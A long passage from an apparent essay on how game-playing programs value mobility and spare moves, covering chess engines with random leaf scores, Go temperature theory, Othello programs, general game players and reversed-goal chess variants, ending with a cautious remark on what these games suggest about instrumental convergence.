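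The verified version with R = 3 solved 71 of the 138 tactical problems after examining 1.4 billion positions, while the ordinary version had needed 11.0 billion to solve as many. The verified version also found 431 of the 434 mates in four and scored 68.5 points out of 100 in games against the same engine using ordinary pruning with R = 2. The test positions excluded those where either player had only a king and pawns, so the puzzle results show that checking a pass helps with missed threats but do not measure how well it detects zugzwang. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, however, Hyatt later tested many variations in the engine Crafty and concluded that verification did not help at all.

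The null move's usefulness also depends on the game. *Learning to Play* says that it typically works well in chess, but that zugzwang matters more in Othello, where programs either leave the null move out or use it differently.

A chess player can prepare for zugzwang by keeping a spare move. Suppose the two kings and pawns stand as before, but there are also pawns elsewhere on the board, all blocked except one Black pawn that can safely advance a single square. Black, who is to move, advances it. White now has to move the king and loses the pawn on e4. Advancing the spare pawn ten moves earlier might have gained Black a little space, but the move was worth far more later. Had Black already used it, Black would have had no spare move left and would have lost the pawn on e5.

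### What a turn is worth in Go

Passing is legal in Go, so a player with no useful move can pass. Beal observed that Go players do this only near the end, when they have nothing more to gain, and that the game ends when both pass in succession. Until then, the difficulty is deciding where a turn is worth most. A Go board often divides into areas that barely affect one another, and a player who answers a move in one area gives up the chance to play first in another.

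In Go, a move is sente if it makes a threat that the opponent has to answer, so the player who made it chooses where to play next. A move is gote if it needs no answer, which leaves the opponent free to play elsewhere. The British Go Journal's *Glossary Of Go Terms* defines the two Japanese terms as gaining and losing the initiative.

Combinatorial game theory, the mathematical study of games made up of separate parts, measures the size of a move by a number called its temperature. *The Economist's View of Combinatorial Games* (Berlekamp, 1996) explains temperature by imagining that a player must pay the opponent a fee for every move. If the fee is high enough, neither player wants to move. The temperature of a part of the game is the highest fee at which moving there is still worthwhile.

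*Go Thermography* (Spight, 2002) gives an example. If Black plays first in one corner, Black kills a group of White stones and is 23 points ahead there. If White plays first, White saves the group and is 8 points ahead, or −8 for Black. Neither result needs another move, so the value of the untouched corner is the average, (23 − 8)/2 = 7.5 points to Black. The temperature is half the difference between the results, (23 + 8)/2 = 15.5. The table shows Black's score after deducting the fee from the score of the player who moves first.

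| Fee for a move | If Black plays first | If White plays first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 2 |
| 15.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 12 |

At a fee of 10, both players gain by moving, since Black prefers 13 to 7.5 and White prefers 2 to 7.5. At a fee of 20, both would lose by moving. At 15.5, moving and waiting are equally good. In a real game, the fee stands for the best move available elsewhere, which a player gives up by playing in the corner. If that move has a temperature of 10, the corner is the better place to play.

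A temperature can also be negative. In a demonstration game that Berlekamp refereed, the two players reached positions where neither would move unless the other compensated him. Zugzwang is the same situation in a game that doesn't allow passing. The king-and-pawn position has a negative temperature because both players would give something up to avoid having the turn. Using the null move in effect assumes that the temperature is above zero.

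Temperature also explains when a threat is sente. Suppose Black gets 5 points in an area by playing there first. If White plays first and Black answers, Black gets 3. If Black ignores White's move, White plays again and Black ends up at −17. Black's answer makes the difference between 3 and −17, so its temperature is 10, and Black will answer as long as nothing elsewhere is hotter. White then reduces Black's area from 5 points to 3 and still has the next turn.

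White's threat works only while the best move elsewhere on the board has a temperature between 2 and 10. If White makes the threat earlier, while that temperature is above 10, Black ignores it and takes the bigger move. Once the temperature falls below 2, Black plays in the area first, which gains 2 points and removes the threat.

Professional Go players can misjudge when to make a forcing move. In 1998 Jiang Zhujiu and Rui Naiwei played a game with a stack of coupons beside the board, where a player could take the top coupon for its value in points instead of placing a stone. Spight analysed the endgame with the players' help. At one point Rui, playing White, took a coupon worth 4 points instead of a forcing move that either player could have made. Black then made two forcing moves that White could have prevented, and Spight put White's loss from them at 1⅝ points. He believed that White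 would have won by 2½ points with the best play from that position, but White lost by half a point.

### Forcing moves that use something up

The fees alone give White no reason to delay a forcing move that Black is sure to answer. Spight wrote that playing sente early is generally a good idea in combinatorial games, but that in Go it is usually better to wait. The reason is ko, a situation where two players could capture single stones from each other forever. The rules forbid a player from recapturing at once when that would repeat the previous position. The player must first move elsewhere, ideally with a threat so large that the opponent has to answer it, and can then recapture. Forcing moves can serve as these threats, but each can be used only once. A player who makes them early, for at most a point or two each, may have none left when a ko worth thirty points appears.

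Forcing moves can also interfere with one another. Suppose two Black stones in Go stand in a line with one empty point between them. White can threaten to cut them apart by playing next to the gap on the left or on the right. Black answers either threat by filling the gap, which removes both threats. A White stone on the left may help in a later fight on the left and be useless in one on the right, so if White plays before knowing where the fight will be, White may give up the more useful threat. Go players use the term aji, literally "taste", for the possibilities that remain in a position, such as a weakness that a player could exploit later. A move that destroys its own side's aji in this way is called aji keshi.

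In *Fighting techniques*, Gherman analysed a similar problem in a position based on a 2007 title match. Black wanted to make two forcing moves, but White's answer to either one would have stopped the other from being forcing. To get both, Black played directly at the weak point and sacrificed two stones. If White captured them in the simplest way, Black could make both forcing moves. But White had a better reply that prevented this, so whether Black could use both options still depended on White's choice.

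In the British Go Journal, Macfadyen (1985) advised players to ask three questions before making a forcing move: whether the opponent will answer, whether this is the last chance to play it, and whether there are other ways to use the same weakness. The answers to the last two can favor opposite choices. *Kikashi* (Macfadyen, 1985), a later article in the series, gave a case where waiting would have been wrong. White was going to capture two black stones in a corner, and Black had only one way left to use them. Macfadyen advised Black to make the forcing move as soon as possible, because it would slow White down by a turn and White might otherwise remove the chance.

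The advice to keep options open therefore doesn't settle which move to play, and knowing only that White values open options isn't enough to predict White's move. White can play a forcing move now in the gap between the two Black stones, which gains a useful stone and keeps the turn but gives up the other threat. White can also play elsewhere, which keeps both threats but lets Black fill the gap and end them. To choose, White has to estimate how much each option is likely to contribute to winning, rather than count the options, because one may be worth far more than the other.

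## Search with random evaluations, 1993 to 2001

In July 1993 Don Beal and Martin Smith, of Queen Mary and Westfield College in London, reported an experiment with a chess engine that had no evaluation function. It searched ahead in the usual way but gave each leaf a random number in place of a score. The engine played at random when it looked one ply ahead, but Beal and Smith (1994) found that its play grew rapidly stronger as they increased the search depth.

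Nobody had written a preference for mobility into this engine, as programmers had done with earlier ones. The preference arose from the search itself.

### The design and the results

A deeper search finds more forced mates, which gives an engine an advantage however it scores the other leaves. Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes how Beal and Smith removed this advantage. They matched the random engine against an opponent that searched to the same depth and also recognised mates, but scored every other leaf as zero and chose at random among moves with equal scores. The players therefore differed only in how they scored leaves that were not mates.

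The games ran automatically. The program recognised stalemate and four endings with too little material to win, but ignored draws by repetition or under the fifty-move rule. It stopped a game after 200 moves and decided it on material, though few games lasted that long.

According to the wiki, a five-ply search won all 100 games against a random player. The wording leaves it unclear whether the search evaluated positions with random numbers or zeros. If it used zeros, the result shows only the value of seeing checkmates.

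In a second experiment, which is easier to interpret, both engines counted material and one added a random number worth less than a pawn. With a five-ply search, the engine with the random number scored 63% against the other. Its score rose to 97% when both engines followed captures to the end before counting material. The capture search probably made so much difference because a material count taken mid-exchange can be wrong by a whole piece, which hides the effect of anything smaller than a pawn.

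How well an engine can play on random numbers alone is less certain. Hyatt, who named the phenomenon the Beal effect, claimed in *Questions for the Stockfish team*, a 2010 forum discussion, that Crafty with a random evaluation played well above 2,000 Elo, and above 1,800 even without its search refinements. Rasjid, Mangar and Daniel Shawul disagreed about this in the same discussion. Shawul gave his own engine random evaluations and scored 7 points in 300 games against TSCP, a simple chess program, which put his engine about 650 Elo points behind. It gave away pieces until it happened to see a mate, and he thought zeros would have worked better. Neither Hyatt nor Shawul reported a match against an engine that used zeros, so their figures don't separate the effect of the random numbers from the effect of seeing mates.

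### How random numbers reward open moves

Suppose each leaf gets a random number between 0 and 1, where higher is better for White. At one ply, each of White's moves leads to a single leaf, so every move has the same chance of getting the highest number.

At two plies, Black chooses the leaf with the lowest number. If Black has n replies, the lowest of the n numbers averages 1/(n + 1), because n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. A move that leaves Black two replies therefore scores 1/3 on average, and a move that leaves four scores 1/5.

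White will usually prefer the first of these moves. It leads to two leaves, and the second move leads to four. The lowest of the six numbers is equally likely to be at any leaf, and whichever move leads to it gets the lower score. That leaf follows the second move with probability 4/6, so White chooses the first move with probability 2/3.

At three plies, White also chooses at the end. If White has m moves in a position, the best of them scores x or less only if all m do, which has probability x<sup>m</sup>. Black has n replies leading to positions of this kind, and White gets more than x only if every one of them offers more than x. The probability of that is (1 − x<sup>m</sup>)<sup>n</sup>. Adding this up over all values of x gives the average score:

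E = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − x<sup>m</sup>)<sup>n</sup> dx

With two Black replies, this comes to 1 − 2/(m + 1) + 1/(2m + 1). If each reply leaves White two moves, the average is 1 − 2/3 + 1/5 = 8/15. If each leaves White four, it is 1 − 2/5 + 1/9 = 32/45. The table also includes the results for four replies.

| | White then has 2 moves | White then has 4 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Black has 2 replies | 0.53 | 0.71 |
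| Black has 4 replies | 0.41 | 0.62 |

White's average rises with the number of moves available to White and falls with the number available to Black. When White chooses between the two moves in the top row, the search picks the one with more follow-ups 11 times in 15.

The same preference for mobility also helps the engine win and keep material. Capturing a piece removes the moves it could have made, so an engine with random leaf scores tends to take pieces and avoid losing its own, even though its evaluation includes no piece values.

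In *An Answer* (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), replying to a question from Hermann Kaindl, Beal pointed out that a mobility term counts moves only at the leaves, while a search over random numbers responds to the number of moves at every depth. He guessed that random numbers might therefore do better than an explicit move count in very deep searches.

In *Random number mobility scores*, Guest (2008), an anonymous hobbyist, roughly compared random numbers with counts of legal moves on 24 standard test positions. Guest reported that a simple program solved 8 positions when it counted only material, 11 when it added a random number and 10 when it added the number of legal moves. Without material, it solved 5 with random numbers and 6 with the move count. Guest ran each version once, and different random numbers could have changed the order. The program solved 15 when it combined material with a more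 refined measure, the number of moves that rooks, bishops and queens would have if pawns were the only other pieces on the board.

### The domination theorem

Levene and Fenner (1995) proved that a two-ply search with random leaf scores plays chess better than a one-ply search, provided that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent. *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* (2001) extended their analysis to any depth, using a relation called domination. One White move dominates another if, at every later level of the search, Black has no more choices after the first move than after the second and White has no fewer. The domination is strict if the number of choices differs at one or more levels. Levene and Fenner proved that when one move strictly dominates another, a search with random leaf scores is more likely to choose the dominating move.

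The proof changes one level of the tree at a time. Giving Black fewer choices at a single level, or giving White more, always makes the search more likely to pick the move. To compare two moves that differ at several levels, Levene and Fenner turned one tree into the other through a series of these steps, which all changed the probability in the same direction.

In one example, move a leaves Black two replies and gives White three moves after each, while move b leaves Black three replies and gives White two moves after each, so a strictly dominates b. If leaves can score only 1 or 2, a gets the best score available in 90% of cases and b in 56%. These figures total more than 100% because the moves often tie. If leaves can take any value from 0 to 1, ties disappear and the search picks a about 75% of the time.

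The theorem assumes that, after a given move, all positions at the same depth have the same number of legal moves. In real chess this number varies widely, since one reply may give check and leave only two legal moves while another leaves forty. Levene and Fenner regarded the simplified tree as a reasonable approximation, in which the number of choices at each level is an average.

However, positions that leave White the same average number of moves can have different average scores. Suppose again that Black has two replies and that each leaves White four moves, for an average score of 0.71. If one reply instead leaves White one move and the other leaves seven, the average is still four moves, but the score drops to 0.49 because Black tends to choose the reply that leaves White one move.

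In many pairs of moves, neither move dominates the other. Levene and Fenner changed move b in their example so that it left Black only one reply. Move a then gives White more choices than b does, but it also gives Black more. The search favours a by a small margin when there are two possible leaf scores, but favours b when there are three or more. Which move it favours therefore depends on how finely the programmer divided the scoring scale, a choice unrelated to the game.

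Levene and Fenner kept the tree the same depth everywhere by giving a finished game one dummy continuation at each level and a random score at the end, even if the game had ended in checkmate. A checkmating move therefore averages 1/2 at any search depth. At two plies, this is far better than an ordinary move that leaves Black 30 replies, which averages 1/31. At three plies, however, an ordinary move averages 0.88 if each side then has 30 choices, so the engine would usually keep its later moves rather than give mate. Beal and Smith's engines avoided this fault by recognising mates and scoring them as wins. An engine that values open moves as a means to checkmate will give them up to win, but one that values them for themselves has a reason not to finish the game.

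### Equal trees and alternating preferences

The preference disappears if every White move leads to a tree with the same number of choices at each level. Each move then has the same chance of receiving the best score, however deep the search goes, so the engine plays at random.

Go comes close to this case, since the number of legal moves hardly depends on how well either side plays. In his reply to Kaindl, Beal therefore acknowledged that random numbers at the leaves might not help in Go. He suggested that adding the number of captured stones to the random score might produce the benefit, but he had not tried it. Adding captures would give the engine some knowledge of Go, so a success would be weaker evidence that the preference comes from search alone.

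Around 1980, Beal and others analysed simple models of game-tree search in which every position had the same number of moves and evaluation errors were independent. In these models, searching deeper made an engine choose worse moves, although in practice it almost always helped. Beal later traced the discrepancy to the assumption of independence, because neighbouring positions in a real game tend to have the same value. Levene and Fenner suspected that giving every position the same number of moves also contributed.

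Another difficulty appears when one White move leads to a more open game for both players. Suppose that each side always has two choices after one White move and four after another. Neither move dominates, since the second gives both players more choice. The average scores are as follows.

| Depth of search | Two choices each | Four choices each | Search tends to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plies | 0.33 | 0.20 | Two choices |
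| 3 plies | 0.53 | 0.62 | Four choices |
| 4 plies | 0.34 | 0.23 | Two choices |

White makes the last choice in a three-ply search and benefits from having more moves to choose from, while Black makes the last choice at two or four plies. *The phenomenon of decision oscillation* (Levene and Fenner, 2023) proved that the preference keeps alternating between odd and even depths once the search is deep enough. It left open whether this is related to a similar fluctuation that programmers see in the scores of real engines.

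Search with random scores therefore consistently favors positions where a player has more choices than the opponent. It does not consistently favor open positions over closed ones. This agrees with Slater's idea that advantage comes from having more mobility than the opponent.

### What deeper search needs in order to help

The domination theorem concerns which moves a search picks, and the moves it picks most often need not be good. Levene and Fenner therefore also assumed that a move is better the more it restricts Black's choices and the less it restricts White's later ones. They called this the mobility assumption and thought it reasonable for chess and Othello.

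Even this assumption doesn't guarantee that searching deeper will help. A move may dominate another for four plies but lose its lead in choices at the fifth. The chance of picking a good move may also fall when the search gets a little deeper and rise again only when it gets deeper still.

Levene and Fenner therefore made a stronger assumption. They divided all moves into good and bad, and assumed that in the extra levels that a deeper search reaches, White has far more choices after good moves than after bad ones, and Black has far more after bad moves than after good ones. Under this assumption, the deeper player should win more than half of the games that are not drawn, provided that the leaf scores come from a large enough range and the deeper search looks at least two plies further. They could not settle whether one extra ply would be enough.

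These results explain how random numbers can produce a preference for mobility, but they rest on the assumption that mobility is good. Evidence for that assumption has to come from actual games. Levene and Fenner cited Hartmann's counts but pointed out that he had measured mobility one move at a time. He had not tested whether players win more often when they keep a lead in mobility over several moves, and a lead of that kind is closer to what domination requires.

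### What the random numbers stand for

One can treat the random numbers as a model of ignorance, in which the engine knows which moves will be available but not which are good. Suppose White can either commit now to one line of play or keep two lines open and choose after learning what each is worth. A single line averages 1/2 and the better of two averages 2/3, so keeping both open has an option value of 1/6.

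The extra 1/6 depends on when White learns the lines' values. Keeping the second line open adds nothing to the average if White must choose before learning them, or if White knows them from the start. For example, if White already knows that the lines are worth 0.7 and 0.4, White gets 0.7 whether White commits now or waits.

Economists reached the same conclusion about decisions that no one can reverse, such as building on wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more later should count the loss of future choices against acting now, even if they are indifferent to risk. In 1979 David Kreps described the preference for flexibility in terms of menus. People who are unsure of their future tastes value a menu by averaging the value of its best item under each taste they might have. If they are sure of their tastes,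 the menu is worth as much as its best item.

Kreps's diners don't know what they will want, whereas chess players know they want checkmate but not which moves lead to it. The theorems on power-seeking, which average over goals, are closer to Kreps's case. The economists' examples also lack an opponent. Learning more can only help someone deciding whether to build on a piece of land, but in chess Black learns more too, and picks the option that is worst for White.

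Unlike all these decision-makers, Beal and Smith's engine never learns anything. On its next turn, it draws new random numbers, which are no better a guide than the old ones. In the model, White benefits from having four moves because White will know which is best. In the experiments, the engine could recognise a good move only if it led to a mate within the search or, in the second experiment, to a gain in material. Having more moves was still useful because one of them was more likely to escape a mate or save a piece, and the engine could find that move when it mattered.

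### Endings with known results

An endgame tablebase lists the exact result, with best play, of every position with only a few pieces. Programmers build one by working backwards from positions where the game is over.

In a tablebase, having more moves available adds no value. A drawn position is worth the same whether White has twenty drawing moves or only one. Counting Black's replies is also a poor guide when their values are known. Suppose one White move leaves Black two replies, worth 0.2 and 0.9 to White, and another leaves four, worth 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Black will hold White to 0.2 after the first move and 0.3 after the second, so White should choose the second, although random scores would favour the first because it leaves Black fewer replies.

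A player who knows every result may still have a practical reason to care about options, because the opponent may not know the results. A tablebase gives the same value to a position where Black has one drawing reply and thirty losing ones as to a position where all thirty-one replies draw, but a human playing Black could easily choose a losing reply in the first.

Álvaro Begué gave a small example in the 2010 discussion with Rasjid and colleagues. A program can easily search noughts and crosses to the end, and every opening move leads to a draw with correct play. Begué's program scored wins and losses exactly but gave each drawn ending a random value. It then tended to choose moves that restricted the opponent and left itself more choices, and it usually started in the centre. The number of legal moves can't explain the choice of first square, since all nine leave the opponent eight replies.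 Because losing moves kept their true scores, the program's choices depended on the number of moves that preserved the draw, which is closer to option value than a count of legal moves is. Against a perfect opponent, though, the choice of first square gained it nothing.

### Turing's doubt after the experiment

Turing had objected that mobility might be only a sign of a good position, in which case pursuing it would not help a player win. Beal and Smith's second match is much closer to the test he wanted than any count of finished games. The two engines searched to the same depth, counted material in the same way, and differed only in the small number added at the leaves, yet one scored 97%. A difference in general skill cannot explain this result, although it might explain the results of Slater's master games. Since the added numbers contained no information about chess, their benefit had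 to come from the way search responds to the shape of the tree.

Besides favouring a player's own mobility, the random numbers favoured positions where the opponent had few replies, and did so at several depths of the tree at once. The match therefore does not support the strategy Turing criticised, which considers only the number of moves available next turn.

The match therefore makes it likely that having more choices than the opponent helps to cause wins at chess, at least for engines that can look only five plies ahead. How much it helps should depend on how much the engine doesn't know. An engine with a complete tablebase would gain nothing from it, even if the correlation Slater found still held. Beal drew a more practical conclusion from the experiment in his reply to Kaindl. He thought a program could start to learn an unknown game without knowing how to evaluate its positions, because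 search over random scores would already give it some guidance far from the end of the game.

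## Other games, other pieces and reversed goals

Almost all the evidence so far that mobility helps comes from chess played for checkmate. Other games have different winning conditions, and some chess variants keep the board and pieces but reverse the aim. Both show which of the things engines value depend on the goal.

### Othello, where discs give the opponent moves

In Othello, each new disc must trap a straight line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move loses the turn. When neither side can move, the player with more discs wins.

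In *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, Paul Rosenbloom, who wrote the program Iago, called the obvious strategy of flipping as many discs as possible on every turn a "miserable failure". At a tournament in January 1981, a greedy program called The Moor led Iago by 32 discs to 2 after 30 moves but lost 51 to 13.

The reason is that a player can move only where there are enemy discs to flip, so The Moor's 32 discs gave Iago plenty of moves, while Iago's two discs gave The Moor very few. Iago then limited The Moor to a few moves and, where possible, to bad ones. Capturing a piece in chess takes moves away from the opponent, but capturing discs in the middle of an Othello game tends to give the opponent more.

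Holding as few discs as possible doesn't work either. In one of Rosenbloom's examples, Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, and both let White take a corner. Corners matter because a disc there can't be flipped and helps make the discs beside it permanent.

Iago's evaluation therefore had no term for the total number of discs. Its four terms all ran from −1000 to 1000, and their weights depended partly on the stage of the game. At move 20 of about 60, the weights were 437 for discs on the edges and corners, 99 for features likely to produce moves later, 90 for current mobility and 36 for permanent discs elsewhere. Mobility had a modest weight, but it also helped Iago win the edges, because a player short of moves may have to give up a corner.

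Iago measured current mobility as 1000(p − o)/(p + o + 2), where p and o are the numbers of squares available to the player and the opponent. Squares open to only one side counted double. Like the measure Slater probably used for chess, this formula ranks a lead of 4 to 1 above a lead of 15 to 11.

Iago won all eight of its games at the tournament, but its formula counted all available moves as equally useful. In one position it had eleven moves, and the formula gave the seven that immediately gave up a corner the same weight as the other four. Option value differs from mobility because it also depends on how useful the available moves are.

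Michael Buro's program Logistello later surpassed Iago and other programs of its generation. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) lists permanent discs, mobility and parity as the main features of an Othello position. Parity concerns which player will make the last move in each empty region, a move the opponent can't answer there, so it is a form of tempo.

An early version of Logistello had 13 features, two of which measured mobility explicitly. The version that beat the world champion Takeshi Murakami 6–0 in 1997 instead used patterns of discs along rows, columns and diagonals, and near the edges. Buro chose these patterns partly because the lines capture mobility, and he fitted about 1.2 million weights to millions of positions.

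An experiment from 1993 gives better evidence that mobility can emerge without a programmer's help. *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (Buro, 1995) describes how Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to play Othello. Their best network learned to use mobility, and it won 70% of its games against a program with no mobility features, even though it looked only one ply ahead and its opponent looked three.

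The programs suggest a sharper distinction between material and mobility than *Learning to Play* drew. Counting discs in mid-game is usually misleading, while counting moves is useful but incomplete.

### Programs that start from the rules

A general game player is a program that receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must work out its own evaluation function. *Strategy Generation and Evaluation for Meta-Game Playing* (Pell, 1993) describes an early one, Metagamer, which could play chess, checkers (draughts), Chinese chess, shogi and many invented games of the same family. Pell supplied general ideas such as mobility, and the program calculated what they implied for each set of rules, without learning from experience.

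*Deriving piece values from mobility* (Pell, 1993) showed the calculation for chess. Metagamer placed each piece on an otherwise empty board and counted the squares it could reach in one move, taking both the average and the maximum over all starting squares. It did the same for "eventual mobility", which also counts squares that take several moves to reach but gives them less weight.

A rook has 14 moves from any square and can reach the other 49 squares in two. Metagamer's figures fit a weight that halves with each move, so the rook's eventual mobility is 1 + 14/2 + 49/4 = 20.25, with the 1 for its own square. A rook's average and maximum are the same for both measures, so its total is 2 × 14 + 2 × 20.25 = 68.5. The other totals were 95.7 for a queen, 44.7 for a bishop, 39.9 for a knight and 5.6 for a pawn.

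Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, covered a wider class of games. His program received the rules as logical statements, with no built-in concept of a board or a piece. It searched these statements for things to count, such as the number of black kings, and played random games to find which counts changed gradually from move to move.

The program then used these counts to estimate three quantities:

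- payoff, P, the likely final score on a scale from 0 to 100
- control, C, one side's lead in available moves, on a scale from −1 to 1
- termination, T, the chance that the game is over

It combined them as follows, where S<sub>P</sub> and S<sub>C</sub> are weights that add up to 1 and favour whichever of payoff and control is steadier:

v = T·P + (1 − T)·[S<sub>C</sub>(50 + 50C) + S<sub>P</sub>·P]

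Cylinder checkers shows how control affects the score. The board's left and right sides join, and a player wins by finishing with more pieces than the opponent, rather than by leaving the opponent unable to move as in ordinary checkers. A king and an ordinary piece count the same in the final score, so a lead of either gives P = 60. But the program found that a king adds 0.087 to control and an ordinary piece only 0.042. With S<sub>C</sub> = 0.659 and T near zero, a lead of one ordinary piece scores 54.8 and a lead of one king scores 56.3, a difference due entirely to mobility.

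Clune tested the method against a version of the same program that scored each position as if the game had just ended. The table gives the average scores.

| Game | Clune's evaluation | Score as if the game had ended | Did control enter the evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 0 | Yes, as the only term |
| Racetrack Corridor | 100 | 10 | Yes, with a low weight |
| Othello | 75 | 25 | No |
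| Cylinder checkers | 59 | 41 | Yes |
| Chinese Checkers | 42 | 30 | No |

The larger margin in chess came against a very weak opponent, which checked only whether a player had already won. Most chess positions contain no checkmate, so it scored them all the same. The smaller margin in cylinder checkers is better evidence about mobility, because the opponent there already counted pieces and Clune's version mainly added the control term. He did not report how many games the programs played.

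In Othello, the program found no steady count that predicted who would have more moves, so its evaluation used only corners and edges. A player's available moves depend on how the discs are arranged, which is hard to predict from simple totals. Mobility still seems to matter in Othello, since the Othello programs Iago and Logistello both used it. In Chinese Checkers, a race to move marbles across a star-shaped board, the program again found no mobility feature and relied on how far its marbles still had to travel.

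Other general game players made less use of mobility. *Fluxplayer* (2007) scored positions by how close they were to meeting the conditions for winning. The program in Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone (2006), *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player*, spread its search over several computers, each set to maximise or minimise a single feature, and so worked without a built-in assumption that more of a feature was better.

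### How much of a piece's value is mobility?

Clune's program valued chess pieces only for the moves they bring. It had found nothing that predicted checkmate, so it set piece values by fitting them to the lead in available moves. If such values match the ones players use, then material in chess is partly a measure of mobility.

Counting moves on an empty board overvalues long-range pieces. A rook averages 14 moves and a knight 5.25, which would make a rook worth eight pawns if a knight is worth three. In the mid-1970s the chess variant designer Ralph Betza improved the count by allowing for other pieces in the way. The Chess Variant Pages' *A Better Way to Calculate Mobility* explains his method with a rook on a1 and a board that is half full. The rook can always reach a2, even if only to capture or defend a piece there. It can reach a3 only if a2 is empty, a chance of 1/2, and a4 only if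 a2 and a3 are both empty, a chance of 1/4.

Betza added up these chances for every direction and averaged them over all 64 squares. For a half-full board, he got 6.0 for a rook and 4.75 for a bishop. He thought these values were much too low because the board empties as the game goes on. With 20.3 pieces on the board, he got 7.88 for the rook and 5.81 for the bishop.

In this last case, 0.68275 is the chance that a square is empty, not the chance that it is occupied, as the page states. Dividing 20.3 pieces by 64 squares gives about 0.317 for an occupied square, which leaves 0.683 for an empty one. The published values also fit only this reading, since the rook's figure would be about 4.8 if just 31.7% of squares were empty.

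The next table rescales the estimates so that a knight is worth 3. Betza's value for the queen is the sum of his values for the rook and bishop.

| Piece | Traditional | Empty-board average | Betza, 20.3 pieces | Metagamer | Clune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 | 13.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Bishop | 3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Knight | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
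| Pawn | 1 | – | – | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The pieces are in roughly the traditional order in the last three columns. Both programs undervalue the pawn, which has low mobility but may later become a queen. Clune's figure for the rook is also much too close to the queen's.

Betza chose the number of pieces that made his values fit, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. In The Chess Variant Pages' *Empty-Board Average Random Mobility*, he called this choice "lying with numbers" and warned that the result could be wrong by as much as a third of a piece's value. His average also gives a knight in the corner as much weight as one in the centre, although players put their pieces on good squares. He thought that attacking or defending the right square mattered far more than average mobility.

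The direction of a move matters too. Betza guessed that a rook's forward move was worth three or four times as much as its retreat. Counting squares gives both moves the same value, although the enemy king and the promotion squares usually lie ahead. Noam Elkies, replying to Pell, pointed out that mobility overrates the bishop because a bishop can only reach squares of one colour. Mobility therefore explains a good part of the value of chess pieces, and the rest depends on where their moves lead.

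### Trying to lose every piece

In losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. Captures are compulsory, and the king can be taken like any other piece. One might expect the value of material simply to change sign, making every extra piece a burden.

Suppose White has only a pawn on b3, Black has only a pawn on a6, and White is to move. White's only move is to b4. Black advances to a5, White has to take the pawn, and Black has nothing left and wins.

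Suppose White also has a rook on h1. White moves the rook to h3, and Black's only move is to a5. White advances the pawn to b4, and Black must take it. White then moves the rook to a3, and Black must take that too. White has no pieces left and wins. The extra rook turned a loss into a win because it gave White a spare move, much as a spare pawn move decides a zugzwang in ordinary chess, and because White could then easily give it away.

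Material can therefore help a player win at losing chess, even though it is a burden at the end. A single position can show that reversing the sign of every piece value would sometimes mislead an engine, but it can't establish a rook's average value.

Mobility has a similarly mixed role. In the example with the rook, White began with 15 legal moves and Black never had more than one, so White's greater choice decided the game. But a count of legal moves can be misleading when captures are compulsory. After opening by moving the d-pawn one square, White would have 27 legal moves if it were White's turn again. Black can reply by moving the g-pawn two squares, into the path of White's bishop, and White's only legal move is then to take the pawn.

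The open line would help the bishop in ordinary chess, but in losing chess Black uses it to get rid of a pawn and force White's next move. An engine for losing chess would need to count the moves a player has left after the opponent offers a piece.

Metagamer's possible evaluation terms included one called "giveaway", which was zero for every chess piece. The name suggests that Pell meant it for games in which players try to lose pieces. If so, he handled the reversed goal with a separate term and could leave the mobility terms unchanged.

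### Forcing the opponent to give checkmate

In a selfmate, White has to force Black to checkmate White, while Black tries to avoid doing so. The usual rules of chess apply, so captures are optional and the kings can't be taken. Selfmates are mainly puzzles, and the following position is a simple one with White to move.

| | King | Other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| White | b1 | Rooks on c1 and h8, bishop on a1 |
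| Black | b3 | Pawn on a3 |

If it were Black's turn, Black would have three legal moves: king to a4, king to b4, or pawn to a2. White moves the rook from h8 to h4, which takes both squares away from the king. Black then has to advance the pawn, which checkmates White. Black's king protects the pawn and guards b2 and c2, while White's own bishop and other rook block a1 and c1.

White needs strong pieces to force Black's moves, so material helps here much as it does in ordinary chess. Restricting Black also helps, provided the one move left is the mating move. But freedom for White's own king now counts against White, who wants the king to have no escape squares. An ordinary engine would score White far ahead before the rook move and reject the move because it allows mate.

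### When the opponent has no moves left

Restricting the opponent can also go too far in a game with ordinary aims. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on e7, and Black has only a king on a8. White can move the queen to b7, which is checkmate and wins, or to c7, which is stalemate and draws the game. An engine that scored only the opponent's mobility would rate these moves equally, because both leave Black with no legal moves.

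The same rule can make a player want fewer moves. If Black would otherwise lose, Black gains half a point by running out of moves while not in check. Engines avoid misjudging stalemates by scoring finished games exactly.

Whether it pays to take away the last move depends on the rules.

| Game | What happens to a player with no legal move |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | Loses if in check, otherwise draws |
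| Ordinary checkers | Loses |
| Othello | Misses a turn, unless neither side can move |
| Losing chess | Wins under common rules, though rules vary |

When Pell encoded chess pieces for Metagamer, he made stalemating the opponent a win, so moving the queen to c7 would have been as good as checkmate. Researchers later used the self-taught program AlphaZero to estimate piece values in chess variants, including one that counts stalemate as a win.

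### How far this goes beyond one goal

Othello, losing chess and selfmates offer some support for instrumental convergence across goals. In all three, a player does well by having useful choices while the opponent has few. This is true even when the player wants to finish with no pieces or with their own king checkmated, because they still have to control the moves that lead there. Having more pieces is a less reliable advantage, since it becomes a disadvantage for much of an Othello game and at the end of a game of losing chess.

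This is a small and uneven sample. The Othello results come from tournaments and fitted evaluations, while the losing chess and selfmate examples are single positions that show what can happen but not how often. All of these games have an opponent, and people designed most of them to offer interesting choices. Goals drawn at random from everything an agent might want could be quite different from the goals in these games.

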